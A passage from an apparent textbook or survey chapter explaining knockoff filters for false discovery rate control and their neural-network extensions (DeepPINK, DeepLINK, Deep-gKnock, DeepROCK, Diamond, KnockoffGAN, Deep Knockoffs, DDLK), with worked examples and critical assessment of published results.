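where $\hat b_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\hat b_{j+p}$ is the weight on its knockoff. The difference between any two importance scores will also do, including scores from a neural network, as long as the method treats features and knockoffs alike. Instead of the difference, the analyst can use the larger of the two scores, with a plus sign if it belongs to the feature and a minus sign if it belongs to the knockoff. For scores of 5 and 4.8, the difference is only 0.2, but this alternative gives 5. The choice affects which features rank highest, but not the validity of the error control.

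To see why, suppose feature $j$ is null and we swap its column with its knockoff's. By the swap property, the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs stays the same. The distribution of the response given these columns also stays the same, because the response depends only on the real features and does not depend on feature $j$ once the others are known.

The whole data set therefore has the same distribution before and after the exchange, and so do the statistics computed from it. The exchange turns $W_j$ into $-W_j$ and changes no other statistic, so $W_j$ is as likely to be 3 as −3, whatever the other statistics are.

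The argument also works for swapping any set of null features with their knockoffs at once. Therefore, given the sizes of all the statistics, the signs of the null statistics are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. If two null features have statistics of sizes 3 and 1.5, each of the four combinations of signs has probability 1/4. The argument fails for a relevant feature because the response depends on that feature, so swapping it with its knockoff changes the relationship between the features and the response.

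This argument does not require the model behind $W$ to be correct or well trained. Even with a network that converged to a poor solution, the $W$ statistics of null features still have random signs.

Random signs make it possible to estimate the number of false positives. Suppose the analyst selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$. The null features among them are the false positives, which the analyst cannot count directly. But for any fixed $t$, the number of null features with $W_j \ge t$ has the same distribution as the number with $W_j \le -t$. That second number is at most the total number of features with $W_j \le -t$, which the analyst can count. Dividing this total by the number of selected features gives an estimate of the false discovery proportion that tends to be too high. Barber and Candès explain that it is usually only slightly too high, because few relevant features with strong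 effects score lower than their knockoffs.

### Choosing the threshold

The knockoff rule sets the threshold at the smallest $t$, among the sizes of the nonzero statistics, for which

$$\frac{\#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the target. The knockoff+ rule adds 1 to the numerator:

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

If no $t$ qualifies, the list is empty.

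Suppose $q = 0.2$ and twelve features have the statistics 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.5, 4, −3, 2.5, 2, −1.5 and 1. The table gives both ratios at the lowest thresholds.

| Threshold $t$ | Features with $W \ge t$ | Features with $W \le -t$ | Knockoff ratio | Knockoff+ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
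| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.143 |

The knockoff rule sets the threshold at 1 and selects all ten features with positive statistics. The knockoff+ rule has to raise the threshold to 4, which leaves seven features selected.

Only knockoff+ holds the FDR at or below $q$. To see how, let $R$ be the number of selected features at its threshold $T$, and let $V^+$ and $V^-$ be the numbers of null features with $W_j \ge T$ and $W_j \le -T$. Since $V^-$ cannot exceed the number of all features with $W_j \le -T$, the rule ensures that $1 + V^- \le qR$. The false discovery proportion therefore satisfies

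$$\frac{V^+}{R} \le q \cdot \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-}.$$

We still need to show that the last fraction is at most 1 on average. If the threshold is fixed and $N$ null features lie beyond it, each with a random sign, the fraction's average is exactly $1 - 2^{-N}$.

The actual threshold depends on the data, so the average could be larger if the rule could stop at a lucky moment. As the threshold rises from zero, null features drop out one at a time. If three positive and two negative ones remain, the fraction is $3/(1+2) = 1$. The next to drop out is positive with probability 3/5, which lowers the fraction to 2/3, and negative with probability 2/5, which raises it to 3/2. The average is therefore still $\tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac25 \cdot \tfrac32 = 1$ after the step. The same calculation works for any counts, except that once no negative ones remain, the fraction can only fall. Since the rule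 uses no information about which of the remaining null features are positive and which are negative, its choice of when to stop cannot raise the average above 1.

*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) applies the same proof to candidate terms of a differential equation. The bound holds at every sample size.

The knockoff rule without the added 1 controls a modified FDR instead:

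$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of null features selected}}{\text{number of features selected} + 1/q}\right] \le q.$$

The modified FDR is almost the same as the FDR for long lists, but controlling it is a much weaker guarantee for short ones. With $q = 0.2$ and 20 null features among 100 selected, the modified proportion is 20/105, or 0.19. A method that always selected exactly one feature, and always a null one, would have an FDR of 100%, but its modified FDR would be only 1/6, below the target of 0.2.

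The knockoff rule can exceed the target FDR by a wide margin. If every feature is null, every selected feature is a false discovery. The statistic largest in absolute value is positive with probability 1/2, and a threshold at that value then gives a ratio of 0/1, so the rule selects at least one feature. Its FDR is therefore at least 50%, whatever the target.

Rajchert and Keich (2022), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition*, show that at the usual targets of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, using any number smaller than 1 either selects exactly the same features as using 1 or fails to control the FDR in some cases. The failing cases are artificial arrangements of null and relevant features, but in simulations with a target of 0.05, the failure already appeared with about 300 hypotheses.

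### Short lists are impossible

Because of the added 1, the knockoff+ ratio is 1 divided by the number of selected features even when no statistic is negative. The rule therefore selects at least $1/q$ features or none. A nonempty selection has at least ten features at $q = 0.1$ and at least twenty at $q = 0.05$.

This matters when the list is meant to explain what a response depends on. Suppose a response depends on exactly three features, and their statistics are far above all the others. At $q = 0.1$, knockoff+ either selects these three along with at least seven null features or returns an empty list. It can return the shortest possible list, which has ten features, only if the seven null statistics largest in absolute value are all positive, which has probability 1/128. An empty list is therefore not evidence that the response depends on none of the features.

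In this example, at least 70% of the features in any nonempty list are false. The guarantee still holds because an empty list counts as a false discovery proportion of zero. For the FDR to stay at 0.1, a nonempty list can appear in at most one data set in seven. Lowering $q$ makes the problem worse because it raises the minimum list length. Raising $q$ to 1/3 would permit a list of three, but the guarantee would then allow a third of the selected features to be false on average.

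Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, call this limit the threshold phenomenon. They simulated 200 clinical trials with five drugs each, where 10 of the 1,000 drugs had an effect. At a target FDR of 0.2, knockoffs found far more of the effective drugs than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but at 0.1 and below they failed. Their remedy, calibrated knockoffs, keeps every feature the knockoff procedure selects and gives the others a second test. This test uses the gap between the target and the knockoff procedure's actual FDR, which is large when the procedure usually selects nothing. The second test adds computation. Most of the paper concerns fixed-design knockoffs in linear models, although it also describes a model-X version.

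Another remedy is to make several knockoffs per feature. With two knockoffs, a null feature outscores both only one time in three, so each failure counts as half a false positive instead of a whole one, and the added 1 becomes 1/2. In *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure* (2018), the minimum selection at $q = 0.1$ falls from 10 features to 5 with two knockoffs and to about 3.3 with three. Power was higher than with one knockoff when few features were relevant and somewhat lower when many were.

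### What the error rate leaves open

Candès and colleagues acknowledge that people care about the false discovery proportion of the list they have, but that the method can control only its average, the FDR. An exercise in Hemerik's text shows that this control still implies a weak limit on the proportion, which reaches $\gamma$ with probability at most $q/\gamma$. With $q = 0.1$, up to one data set in five could produce a list that is at least half false. The list also depends on the random draw of the knockoffs, so a second run on the same data can give a different list.

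Controlling the FDR also does not ensure that the method finds anything. If each knockoff were an exact duplicate of its feature, the swap property would hold perfectly, but no model could consistently give the feature a higher importance score than its copy. *Whiteout* (2021) identifies conditions in the fixed-design setting under which even the best possible knockoff procedure loses nearly all its power, although the effects are strong enough for a strict conventional test to detect. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists constructing high-power knockoffs as a research direction.

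The guarantee covers the list as a whole and does not give a probability for any single feature. In the example with twelve features, the feature with a statistic of 9 is probably less likely to be null than the one with a statistic of 4, but knockoff+ does not estimate the difference. The guarantee also does not apply to part of a list. A biologist who receives 50 genes at $q = 0.1$ and follows up only the five most surprising ones may have picked mostly null genes, since a null gene is more likely to look surprising than one with a known role in the disease.

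## Networks that compare each feature with its knockoff

An analyst can use the knockoff filter with a neural network by feeding the features and their knockoffs into an ordinary network as a single list of inputs. Lu and colleagues tried this and found that the network often selected few of the relevant features. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 3,000 features, 10 of them relevant, it had an FDR of 0.046 but a power of only 0.31. In the simulation with 200 features described earlier, its power was zero.

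In such a network, a feature and its knockoff have separate first-layer weights. If the first hidden layer has 3,000 units, training has to fit 3,000 weights each for the feature and its knockoff from 1,000 examples, and the difference between their scores contains the noise in all 6,000. Even a little noise can prevent any features from being selected. Suppose the target false discovery rate is 0.2, and two null features have negative statistics larger in magnitude than those of all ten relevant features. Knockoff+ then has to select at least 15 features to include any of the relevant ones, so at least five of those it selects must be null.

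### The paired layer

DeepPINK, the network that Lu and colleagues designed to solve this problem, has an extra layer with one unit per feature. Unit $j$ computes

$$F_j = z_j x_j + \tilde z_j \tilde x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the feature, $\tilde x_j$ is its knockoff, and $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ are learned weights. The results go into an ordinary network with two hidden layers and a lasso penalty. The feature and its knockoff share every weight after the paired layer, so the comparison between them comes down to two numbers.

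The weights on a feature and its knockoff start from the same value. If the real feature's weight started higher, null features would tend to end up with larger weights than their knockoffs, and the signs of their knockoff statistics would no longer be random.

The importance scores also take the later layers into account. Let $W^{(0)}$ hold the weights that connect each paired unit to the rest of the network, and let $W^{(1)}$, $W^{(2)}$ and $W^{(3)}$ be the weight matrices that follow. Lu and colleagues multiply these together to get one number per pair,

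$$w = W^{(0)} \odot \big(W^{(1)} W^{(2)} W^{(3)}\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The scores are $Z_j = z_j w_j$ for the feature and $\tilde Z_j = \tilde z_j w_j$ for its knockoff, and the knockoff statistic is

$$W_j = Z_j^2 - \tilde Z_j^2 = w_j^2\,(z_j^2 - \tilde z_j^2).$$

The sign of $W_j$ therefore depends only on the paired layer, while the later layers affect its size. For example, with $z_j = 0.8$, $\tilde z_j = 0.3$ and $w_j = 2$, $W_j$ is $4 \times 0.55 = 2.2$. With the same paired weights but $w_j = 0.1$, it is 0.0055.

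The formula for $w$ ignores the nonlinear functions between the layers, so it can miss an important feature. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, using two hidden units with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. The products of the weights add up to zero, so the feature gets a score of zero even though it determines the response. This reduces power, but the error control still holds because it works with any score that treats features and knockoffs alike.

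### How much power the paired layer adds

With a target FDR of 0.2, Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK on correlated, normally distributed features. They made the knockoffs with the formula for normal features, using an estimated covariance structure, and repeated each simulation 20 times. In the nonlinear version, the response was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 features, plus noise. The table gives the FDR, then the power. DeepLIFT scores each input of a trained network by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input.

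| Features | DeepPINK | Ordinary network | DeepLIFT | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 / 0.98 | 0.17 / 0.89 | 0.24 / 0.90 | 0 / 0 |
| 200 | 0.042 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.034 / 0.067 | 0.020 / 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 / 1 | 0.037 / 0.16 | 0.013 / 0.33 | 0.081 / 0.17 |
| 3,000 | 0.051 / 1 | 0.046 / 0.31 | 0.14 / 0.44 | 0.087 / 0.17 |

DeepPINK found nearly all the relevant features for every number of features tested. The ordinary network did well with 50 features, found nothing with 200, and found some again with larger numbers. DeepPINK's hidden-layer width and penalty strength both depend on the number of features. If the ordinary network followed the same rule, the rows differ in network as well as in problem.

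When the response was a linear function of 30 features, the ordinary network's power dropped from 0.95 with 400 features in total to 0.40 with 1,000. DeepPINK's power was never below 0.95. A few of the other methods' FDRs exceeded the target, including 0.29 for the ordinary network in one linear setting. Twenty repetitions are too few to tell whether these excesses were due to chance or imperfect knockoffs.

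The simulations do not test the weakness in the importance formula. A linear function and a cube both rise steadily, so the contributions of different hidden units are unlikely to cancel as they do for $|x|$.

*DeepPIG* keeps the paired layer and adds stochastic gates of the kind described earlier.

### HIV mutations and gut bacteria

On real data, nobody knows which features are null, so Lu and colleagues compared DeepPINK's selections with outside evidence. For one data set, which records mutations in HIV samples and each sample's resistance to various drugs, the evidence was a list of mutations associated with treatment by drugs of the same class. For the drug amprenavir, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations, all on the list. Across 13 drugs in two classes, DeepPINK had at least as much power as the original linear knockoff filter for 9 drugs and as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for 10. Its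 share of selections off the list was similar to the linear filter's and smaller than that of Benjamini–Hochberg.

This is fairly strong support, because the list existed before the selection. But the list covers a whole class of drugs, so a mutation on it may still be null for a particular drug once the other mutations are known. The knockoffs are also a concern, because Lu and colleagues describe only the construction for normally distributed features, and a mutation is either present or absent. Swapping a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 with a continuous knockoff changes the joint distribution, so the swap property fails and the guarantee does not strictly apply.

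The other data set covers 98 healthy volunteers. The features are 214 nutrients in their diets and 87 genera of gut bacteria, and the response is body-mass index. DeepPINK selected eight nutrients and eight genera. An earlier lasso analysis had selected four genera, including three of these eight, but it used the same volunteers, so the overlap is not independent confirmation.

Lu and colleagues also found a publication to support each of the 16 selections. This is weak evidence, because researchers have linked many nutrients to body weight, and they did no comparable search for the nutrients DeepPINK left out. For dietary phosphatidylcholine, the supporting publication is a trial of injections into the fat under the skin. The eight nutrients also overlap. Two are phosphatidylcholine with and without supplements, and another two are amino acids from the sweetener aspartame.

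### Features that share hidden causes

Genomic features often vary together because a few hidden factors, such as the type of cell, affect many of them at once. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepLINK*, use this structure to make the knockoffs. Their method treats each feature as a function of the hidden factors plus independent noise:

$$x_j = c_j(f) + e_j.$$

An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs after compressing them into a few numbers, estimates the part of each feature that comes from the factors. The knockoff combines this part with fresh noise. A network with a paired layer then compares each feature with its knockoff, as in DeepPINK.

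If the analyst knew the factors exactly, the knockoffs would be valid, because the features are independent of one another once the factors are fixed. Suppose $x_j = 2f + e_j$, where $f$ and $e_j$ both have variance 1. The knockoff is $2f + \tilde e_j$, where $\tilde e_j$ is an independent copy of $e_j$. It has the same relationship to every other feature as $x_j$ does, and its correlation with $x_j$ is 0.8.

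When the autoencoder is estimated, the quality of the knockoffs depends on how much it compresses the features. If it compresses them too much, part of their shared variation ends up in the noise, and redrawing the noise independently destroys real correlations, so the FDR can exceed its target. If it compresses them too little, it reproduces each feature's own noise, and the knockoffs become near-copies of the features, which makes it hard for a relevant feature to score higher than its knockoff.

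### Selecting groups of features

When several features measure nearly the same thing, it can be easier to test whether the group matters than whether each feature does. *Deep-gKnock* (Zhu and Zhao, 2019) adapts DeepPINK to groups that the analyst defines in advance. A group is null if it adds no information about the response once all the other groups are known, and the method controls the expected share of null groups among those selected.

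Group knockoffs only have to preserve the joint distribution when whole groups are swapped with their knockoffs, so they can differ much more from the originals. Individual knockoffs for two features with a correlation of 0.95 have to be close copies of the originals, as in the earlier example. If the same two features form a group that is unrelated to the other groups, their knockoffs can be a fresh draw of the pair, which has zero correlation with the original pair. In the hospital example, grouping the two lactate readings would make it easier to detect that lactate matters but would not reveal which reading does.

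Each group of features shares a network unit with its knockoff, and the squared weights of each side replace DeepPINK's two single weights. Zhu and Zhao simulated 1,000 features in 100 groups, 20 of them relevant, with a target group FDR of 0.2. For a linear response, group FDR ranged from 0.11 to 0.23, and power was at least 0.95. For a nonlinear response, group FDR ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 and power from 0.53 to 0.94. On the same nonlinear data, Group-SLOPE, a penalized linear method, had a group FDR of up to 0.57 and power of at most 0.45.

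Zhu and Zhao write that Deep-gKnock controls the group FDR in all settings, although 6 of its 30 results are above 0.2. Most of these could be random variation. One combination of settings occurs twice in their linear simulations, and its FDR was 0.20 one time and 0.17 the other. The highest value, 0.25, is harder to explain this way.

Zhu and Zhao also applied the method to 97 men with prostate cancer. They represented each numerical measurement by a group of five curves so that its effect could be nonlinear. At a target of 0.2, Deep-gKnock selected two of the eight groups, cancer volume and prostate weight. But the threshold rule they give is knockoff+, which cannot select fewer than five groups at this target. They may have left out the added 1, which leaves only a weak guarantee for short lists.

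Zhu and Zhao also applied Deep-gKnock to 106 yeast proteins that regulate genes. Experiments had already linked 21 of these proteins to the cell cycle. Deep-gKnock selected five groups containing 26 proteins, including 11 of the 21. Zhu and Zhao calculate a 0.2% probability that 26 proteins drawn at random would include that many. But the method selects whole groups of similar proteins, and all four proteins in one group are among the 21, so chance could produce 11 more often than the calculation suggests.

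### Interactions between features

A network can also combine features in ways that a list of individual features doesn't show. Two features interact in a function $f$ if $f$ can't be written as a sum of two functions, one that doesn't depend on the first feature and one that doesn't depend on the second. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact in $x_1x_2$ but not in $\log(x_1x_2)$, which equals $\log x_1 + \log x_2$.

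*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) looks for pairs of interacting features and tries to control the share of false pairs. It trains a network with a paired layer and computes an interaction score for every pair of inputs, including knockoffs. Pairs that contain a knockoff cannot be real interactions, so they serve as controls. Among the pairs that score above a given cutoff, let $N_0$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of pairs with zero, one and two knockoffs. The estimated number of false pairs among the $N_0$ pairs of original features is $N_1 - N_2$.

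To see why, suppose that $a$ of the original pairs above the cutoff contain two null features and $b$ contain one null and one relevant feature. Each pair of null features has two counterparts with one knockoff and one counterpart with two, and each counterpart scores above the cutoff as often as the original pair. These counterparts add about $2a$ to $N_1$ and $a$ to $N_2$. For pairs with one relevant feature, the main counterpart replaces the null feature with its knockoff, which adds about $b$ to $N_1$. The difference $N_1 - N_2$ is therefore about $(2a + b) - a = a + b$, the number of false pairs. With 20 original pairs, 5 pairs with one knockoff and 2 with two, the estimate is 3 false pairs out of 20, or 15%.

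This calculation leaves out pairs of relevant features that do not interact. Selecting such a pair as an interaction is a false discovery, but no pair containing a knockoff resembles it, because a knockoff does not predict the response the way a relevant feature does. The random-sign argument of the ordinary knockoff filter does not cover these pairs either, since it applies only to null features.

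Raw interaction scores are high even for pairs of features whose effects only add. One of the scores in *DeepROCK* multiplies two features' weights within each hidden unit and sums the products. If a single unit computes $x_1 + x_2$, both weights are large, and so is their product. When Chen and colleagues used raw scores in simulations, power was nearly perfect but the FDR was above its target.

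Their remedy is to divide each raw score by the geometric mean of the two features' individual importance scores:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{|s_{ij}|}{\sqrt{|s_i\, s_j|}}.$$

Suppose two relevant features that do not interact each have an individual score of 10, and their raw interaction score is 4. Two knockoffs each have an individual score of 0.1, and their raw interaction score is 0.04. Calibration gives both pairs a score of 0.4, which makes the knockoffs a fair control. A real interaction with a raw score of 20, between features with individual scores of 10, would get a calibrated score of 2.

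The simulations used 20,000 examples and ten functions of 30 features, 10 of which were relevant. With calibrated scores, the FDR stayed well below the target of 0.2, and the paired layer raised the power considerably. The features were independent and uniformly distributed, which makes knockoffs easy to construct. The calibration is a plausible correction, but nothing ensures that the calibrated scores have the same distribution for non-interacting relevant features and knockoffs.

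### Diamond and the meaning of a false interaction

The same group replaced the division with a regression in Diamond. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Diamond as a method for many kinds of model. *Error-controlled interaction discovery in deep neural networks* also introduces Diamond, and its abstract is almost identical to DeepROCK's, so it makes sense to treat DeepROCK and Diamond as stages of one method.

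Diamond predicts each raw interaction score from the two features' individual scores and keeps what is left over:

$$s_{ij} = e_{ij} - g_i(e_i) - g_j(e_j) - b_{ij}.$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the raw interaction score, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the individual scores, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are flexible curves, and $b_{ij}$ allows for biases unrelated to the response. If two important features have a raw score of 4 and the regression predicts 3.8, only the remaining 0.2 counts as interaction. The estimated FDR is then $(N_1 - N_2)/N_0$. The formula in *DeepROCK* divides by all pairs above the cutoff, including those with knockoffs, which gives a lower estimate.

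In simulations with the same ten functions, Diamond kept the FDR below the target of 0.2 with feedforward networks, transformers and tree-based models. With a convolutional network, which is poorly suited to tabular data, Diamond had less power but the FDR stayed within the target. The three alternatives all exceeded the target, including one that scored each pair of features by the DeepPINK result for the less certain feature.

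Chen and colleagues also claim that Diamond withstands badly made knockoffs. They tested this with knockoffs made by shuffling each feature's values among the examples. But the features were independent, so shuffling produced knockoffs that were in effect valid. Shuffling fails when features are correlated, as in the experiment by Barber and Candès described earlier, and the claim remains untested for such features.

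Both methods were applied to 7,809 stretches of fruit fly DNA to find which proteins jointly switch genes on. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, DeepROCK selected 17 protein pairs with one interaction score and 14 with another. Of the 17, 9 were on a list of well-established physical interactions, 3 more were in a database of experimental results, and 5 (29%) had no direct support. Of the 14, 7 were on the list, 4 more were in the database, and 3 (21%) had no direct support.

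Chen and colleagues explain the remaining pairs by transitive effects. If protein A interacts with B, and B with C, they expect a high score for A and C too. In the Diamond paper, they add that such pairs fit the definition of an interaction, but this is not generally true. The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ is a sum of one part without $x_3$ and another without $x_1$, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not interact in it. A method that reports this pair has made a false discovery, and the transitive explanation is flexible enough that it could be applied to many other false discoveries. An unsupported pair may also be a real interaction that nobody has studied, so the 29% and 21% are not estimates of the FDR.

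The evidence is weaker still in the medical examples. In a study of 442 people with diabetes, Diamond reported an interaction between body-mass index and blood triglycerides with three kinds of model. The cited publications link both features to diabetes, but that would be true even if their effects were additive. A transformer trained on the same data gave two different interactions, one between blood pressure and a type of cholesterol and the other between age and sex. The selected interactions therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

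### Scoring weights by the penalty they survive

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, do not use the paired layer. They train an ordinary network on features and knockoffs many times, with an increasingly strong lasso penalty on all the weights. A weight's score is the largest penalty at which it remains nonzero. In the one-layer filter, a feature's importance $z_j$ is the sum of the scores of its first-layer weights. If a feature's weights have scores of 0.2 and 0.5, and its knockoff's have scores of 0.1 and 0.3, their importances are 0.7 and 0.4. The knockoff statistic is the larger importance, with a plus sign if it belongs to the feature and a minus sign if it belongs to the knockoff, so here it is 0.7.

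The multiple-layer filter multiplies these scores by the product of all the weight matrices, much as DeepPINK does. Another version trains the network ten times and keeps the features selected in at least half of the runs. The scores can also be used to prune the network. In one experiment, deleting low-scoring weights changed the average accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Two details of the selection rule favour real features over knockoffs. The threshold omits the 1 that knockoff+ adds, and the one-layer filter counts a tie between a feature and its knockoff as a win for the feature. Ties can occur because training covers only a limited number of penalty strengths. If 10% of null features tied with their knockoffs and the rest split evenly, 55% of null features would have positive signs and 45% negative ones, so the rule would underestimate the number of false positives.

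A more basic problem is that Liao and colleagues use fixed-design knockoffs, whose guarantee covers only linear models with normal noise and scores computed from inner products. A classifier's yes-or-no response does not follow the linear model, and a network can detect differences between a feature and its knockoff that the inner products do not reflect.

For example, suppose the features are independent, have variance 1 and are strongly skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. The construction then produces knockoffs that are uncorrelated with every feature and need not be skewed. A null feature's extreme values may make it easier for the network to fit noise with that feature than with its knockoff, and the feature would then score higher than its knockoff more than half the time. This matters less for jointly normal features, because their means and covariances determine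 their joint distribution.

The fixed-design guarantee therefore does not apply to these filters, and Liao and colleagues do not claim that it does. They describe their results as evidence that the error rate depends on the features' distribution. In a test with a yes-or-no response, 100 normally distributed features (33 of them relevant) and a target FDR of 0.1, the one-layer filter had an FDR of 0.00 and a power of 0.43. The multiple-layer filter had an FDR of 0.15 and a power of 0.94. Combining the two filters over ten training runs gave an FDR of 0.00 and a power of 0.97. However, the same combination had an FDR of 0.29 in a three-class problem with 10 relevant features, even though the features were again normally distributed.

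With skewed features from a gamma distribution, the reported FDR was as high as 0.30, but that figure comes from an impossible setting with 200 relevant features out of 150. In another setting, all 150 features are relevant, so the FDR must be zero, yet the reported values for gamma features range from 0.08 to 0.25. Without these two settings, the highest FDR for gamma features is 0.29. One FDR also has a reported standard deviation of 0.88, which is impossible for a proportion. These errors make all the figures less trustworthy.

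Liao and colleagues compare their filters with DeepPINK and DeepLINK on one simulated data set with 33 relevant features. DeepPINK selected three features, one of them relevant, and DeepLINK selected four, all relevant. The combined filter selected 32, all relevant. DeepPINK's false discovery proportion was therefore 67%, but one list is too little to estimate its FDR. Knockoff+, which Lu and colleagues used in their simulations, could not have selected only three features at a target FDR of 0.1.

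On 569 breast tumour samples with 30 features, Liao and colleagues set the target false discovery rate to 0.01. Knockoff+ cannot select any features at this target because it would have to select at least 100. Their rule, which omits the 1 that knockoff+ adds, selected between 2 and 21 features, depending on the filter. A network using the seven features from the repeated one-layer filter classified 98.25% of samples correctly, compared with 95.61% for DeepPINK's two features. This suggests that the seven features together contain more information about the diagnosis, but it does not show that the false discovery rate was below 0.01.

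## Generating knockoffs with GANs and other deep models

Constructing model-X knockoffs requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which is unknown for most data. The usual shortcut is to estimate the means and covariances and apply the formula for normally distributed features. This produces knockoffs called second-order because they match only means and covariances. Skewed laboratory values, counts and clustered data may need a closer match, and since 2018 researchers have trained neural networks to generate knockoffs.

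Such a network, called the generator, takes one example's features $x$ and some random noise and outputs the knockoffs $\tilde x$. Unlike an image generator, which has real photographs to imitate, it has no sample of correct knockoffs to learn from. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) add in *Deep Knockoffs* that the correct knockoffs are not unique. The training criterion therefore has to measure the swap property directly, by checking whether exchanging features with their knockoffs changes the joint distribution.

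A single feature that records a fair coin flip shows the difficulty. Suppose the generator ignores the feature and outputs heads 80% of the time. Then "feature tails, knockoff heads" has probability 0.4, and the reverse has probability 0.1. Swapping the feature with its knockoff exchanges these two probabilities, which changes the joint distribution and violates the swap property.

Now suppose the generator repeats the feature with probability $c$ and reverses it otherwise. Both mixed outcomes have probability $(1-c)/2$, so the swap property holds for every $c$. At $c = 1/2$ the knockoff is independent of the feature, which is ideal. At $c = 1$ it is a perfect copy, so no score can favour the feature over it. At $c = 0$ it is always the opposite, which is just as useless to a flexible model because the feature can be recovered from it exactly. A criterion that measures only the swap property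 gives all three the same rating, so the generator also needs an incentive to make the knockoffs differ from the features.

### KnockoffGAN's four networks

*KnockoffGAN* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains a generator with a discriminator, a stability network and a power network. The generator takes the features and noise as input, and its training objective combines terms from the other three networks.

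An ordinary discriminator would be too weak here. A fresh random draw of all the features would pass its test, even though, like the shuffled copies described earlier, it would have lost its correlations with the real features. KnockoffGAN instead picks a random set of positions and swaps the features there with their knockoffs. The discriminator receives the result and estimates, for each position $j$, the probability $d_j$ that a swap took place. With $b_j = 1$ for a swapped position and 0 otherwise, its training minimizes the average of

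$$-\sum_j \big[b_j \log d_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-d_j)\big],$$

while the generator's training pushes this loss up. For the generator that outputs 80% heads, a discriminator that receives tails in the feature's place and heads in the knockoff's can put the probability of no swap at $0.4/(0.4+0.1)$, or 80%. With valid knockoffs, it can do no better than $d_j = 1/2$ everywhere, a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per feature.

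The stability network receives whole feature vectors and whole knockoff vectors, without swaps, and scores each one. It is trained to widen the gap between the two groups' average scores, subject to a limit on how steeply the score may change, while the generator is trained to narrow that gap. The widest possible gap under this limit is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance still provides a useful gradient when the two distributions barely overlap, as often happens early in training.

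The power network discourages copying. It estimates the mutual information between each feature and its knockoff, a measure of dependence that is zero only if they are independent. To do so, it learns a function $T$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[T(x_j, \tilde x_j)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(x_j, \tilde x_j')}\big],$$

where $\tilde x_j'$ is the knockoff from a different example. If a feature and its own knockoff are independent, $T$ cannot distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones, and the maximum is zero. For the coin, both the perfect copy and the perfect opposite have a mutual information of $\log 2$. Simply minimizing the correlation would favour the perfect opposite, with its correlation of −1.

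Correlation between features limits how far the generator can reduce this dependence. For example, two features with a correlation of 0.95 need knockoffs that closely resemble them. Making those knockoffs less similar would violate the swap property, so if the power term has too much weight, even null features may score higher than their knockoffs.

Jordon and colleagues report that KnockoffGAN selects features as well as the original model-X generator when the features are normally distributed, and better when they are not, including on a real data set. The original generator assumes normal features, so KnockoffGAN's advantage on non-normal features supports learning the distribution rather than assuming it, but does not show that a GAN is the best way to learn it.

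### Alternatives to the discriminator

Deep Knockoffs replace the discriminator with a fixed formula for the distance between two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathbb{E}[k(A, A')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(A, B)] + \mathbb{E}[k(B, B')].$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are independent draws from one distribution, $B$ and $B'$ are independent draws from the other, and the kernel $k$ is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the distributions are the same, points from different samples are as close on average as points from the same sample, and the expression is zero. With a kernel that is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise, the expression comparing the 80% heads generator's pair before and after a swap equals $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$.

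Each training step uses two swaps between features and their knockoffs, one of every feature and one of a random half. Romano and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if and only if the knockoffs are valid. They add a penalty for mismatched means and covariances, which shortens training. A second penalty pushes each feature's correlation with its knockoff towards the lowest nonnegative value that the formula for normally distributed features allows. They expected their method to need less tuning than KnockoffGAN, which has four interacting networks, but did not compare the two because both appeared at about the same time.

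Liu and Zheng's auto-encoding knockoffs (2018) use an autoencoder, as DeepLINK does. Sudarshan, Tansey and Ranganath point out in *Deep direct likelihood knockoffs* (2020) that this works only if the features depend on a few hidden variables. Allowing more hidden variables can reduce power, as it does in DeepLINK.

Their own method, DDLK, uses explicit probability densities. It first fits a density $\hat q(x)$ to the features. It then trains a conditional density $\hat q(\tilde x \mid x)$ for the knockoffs to minimize

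$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\hat q(x)\,\hat q(\tilde x \mid x)}{\hat q(u)\,\hat q(\tilde u \mid u)}\right],$$

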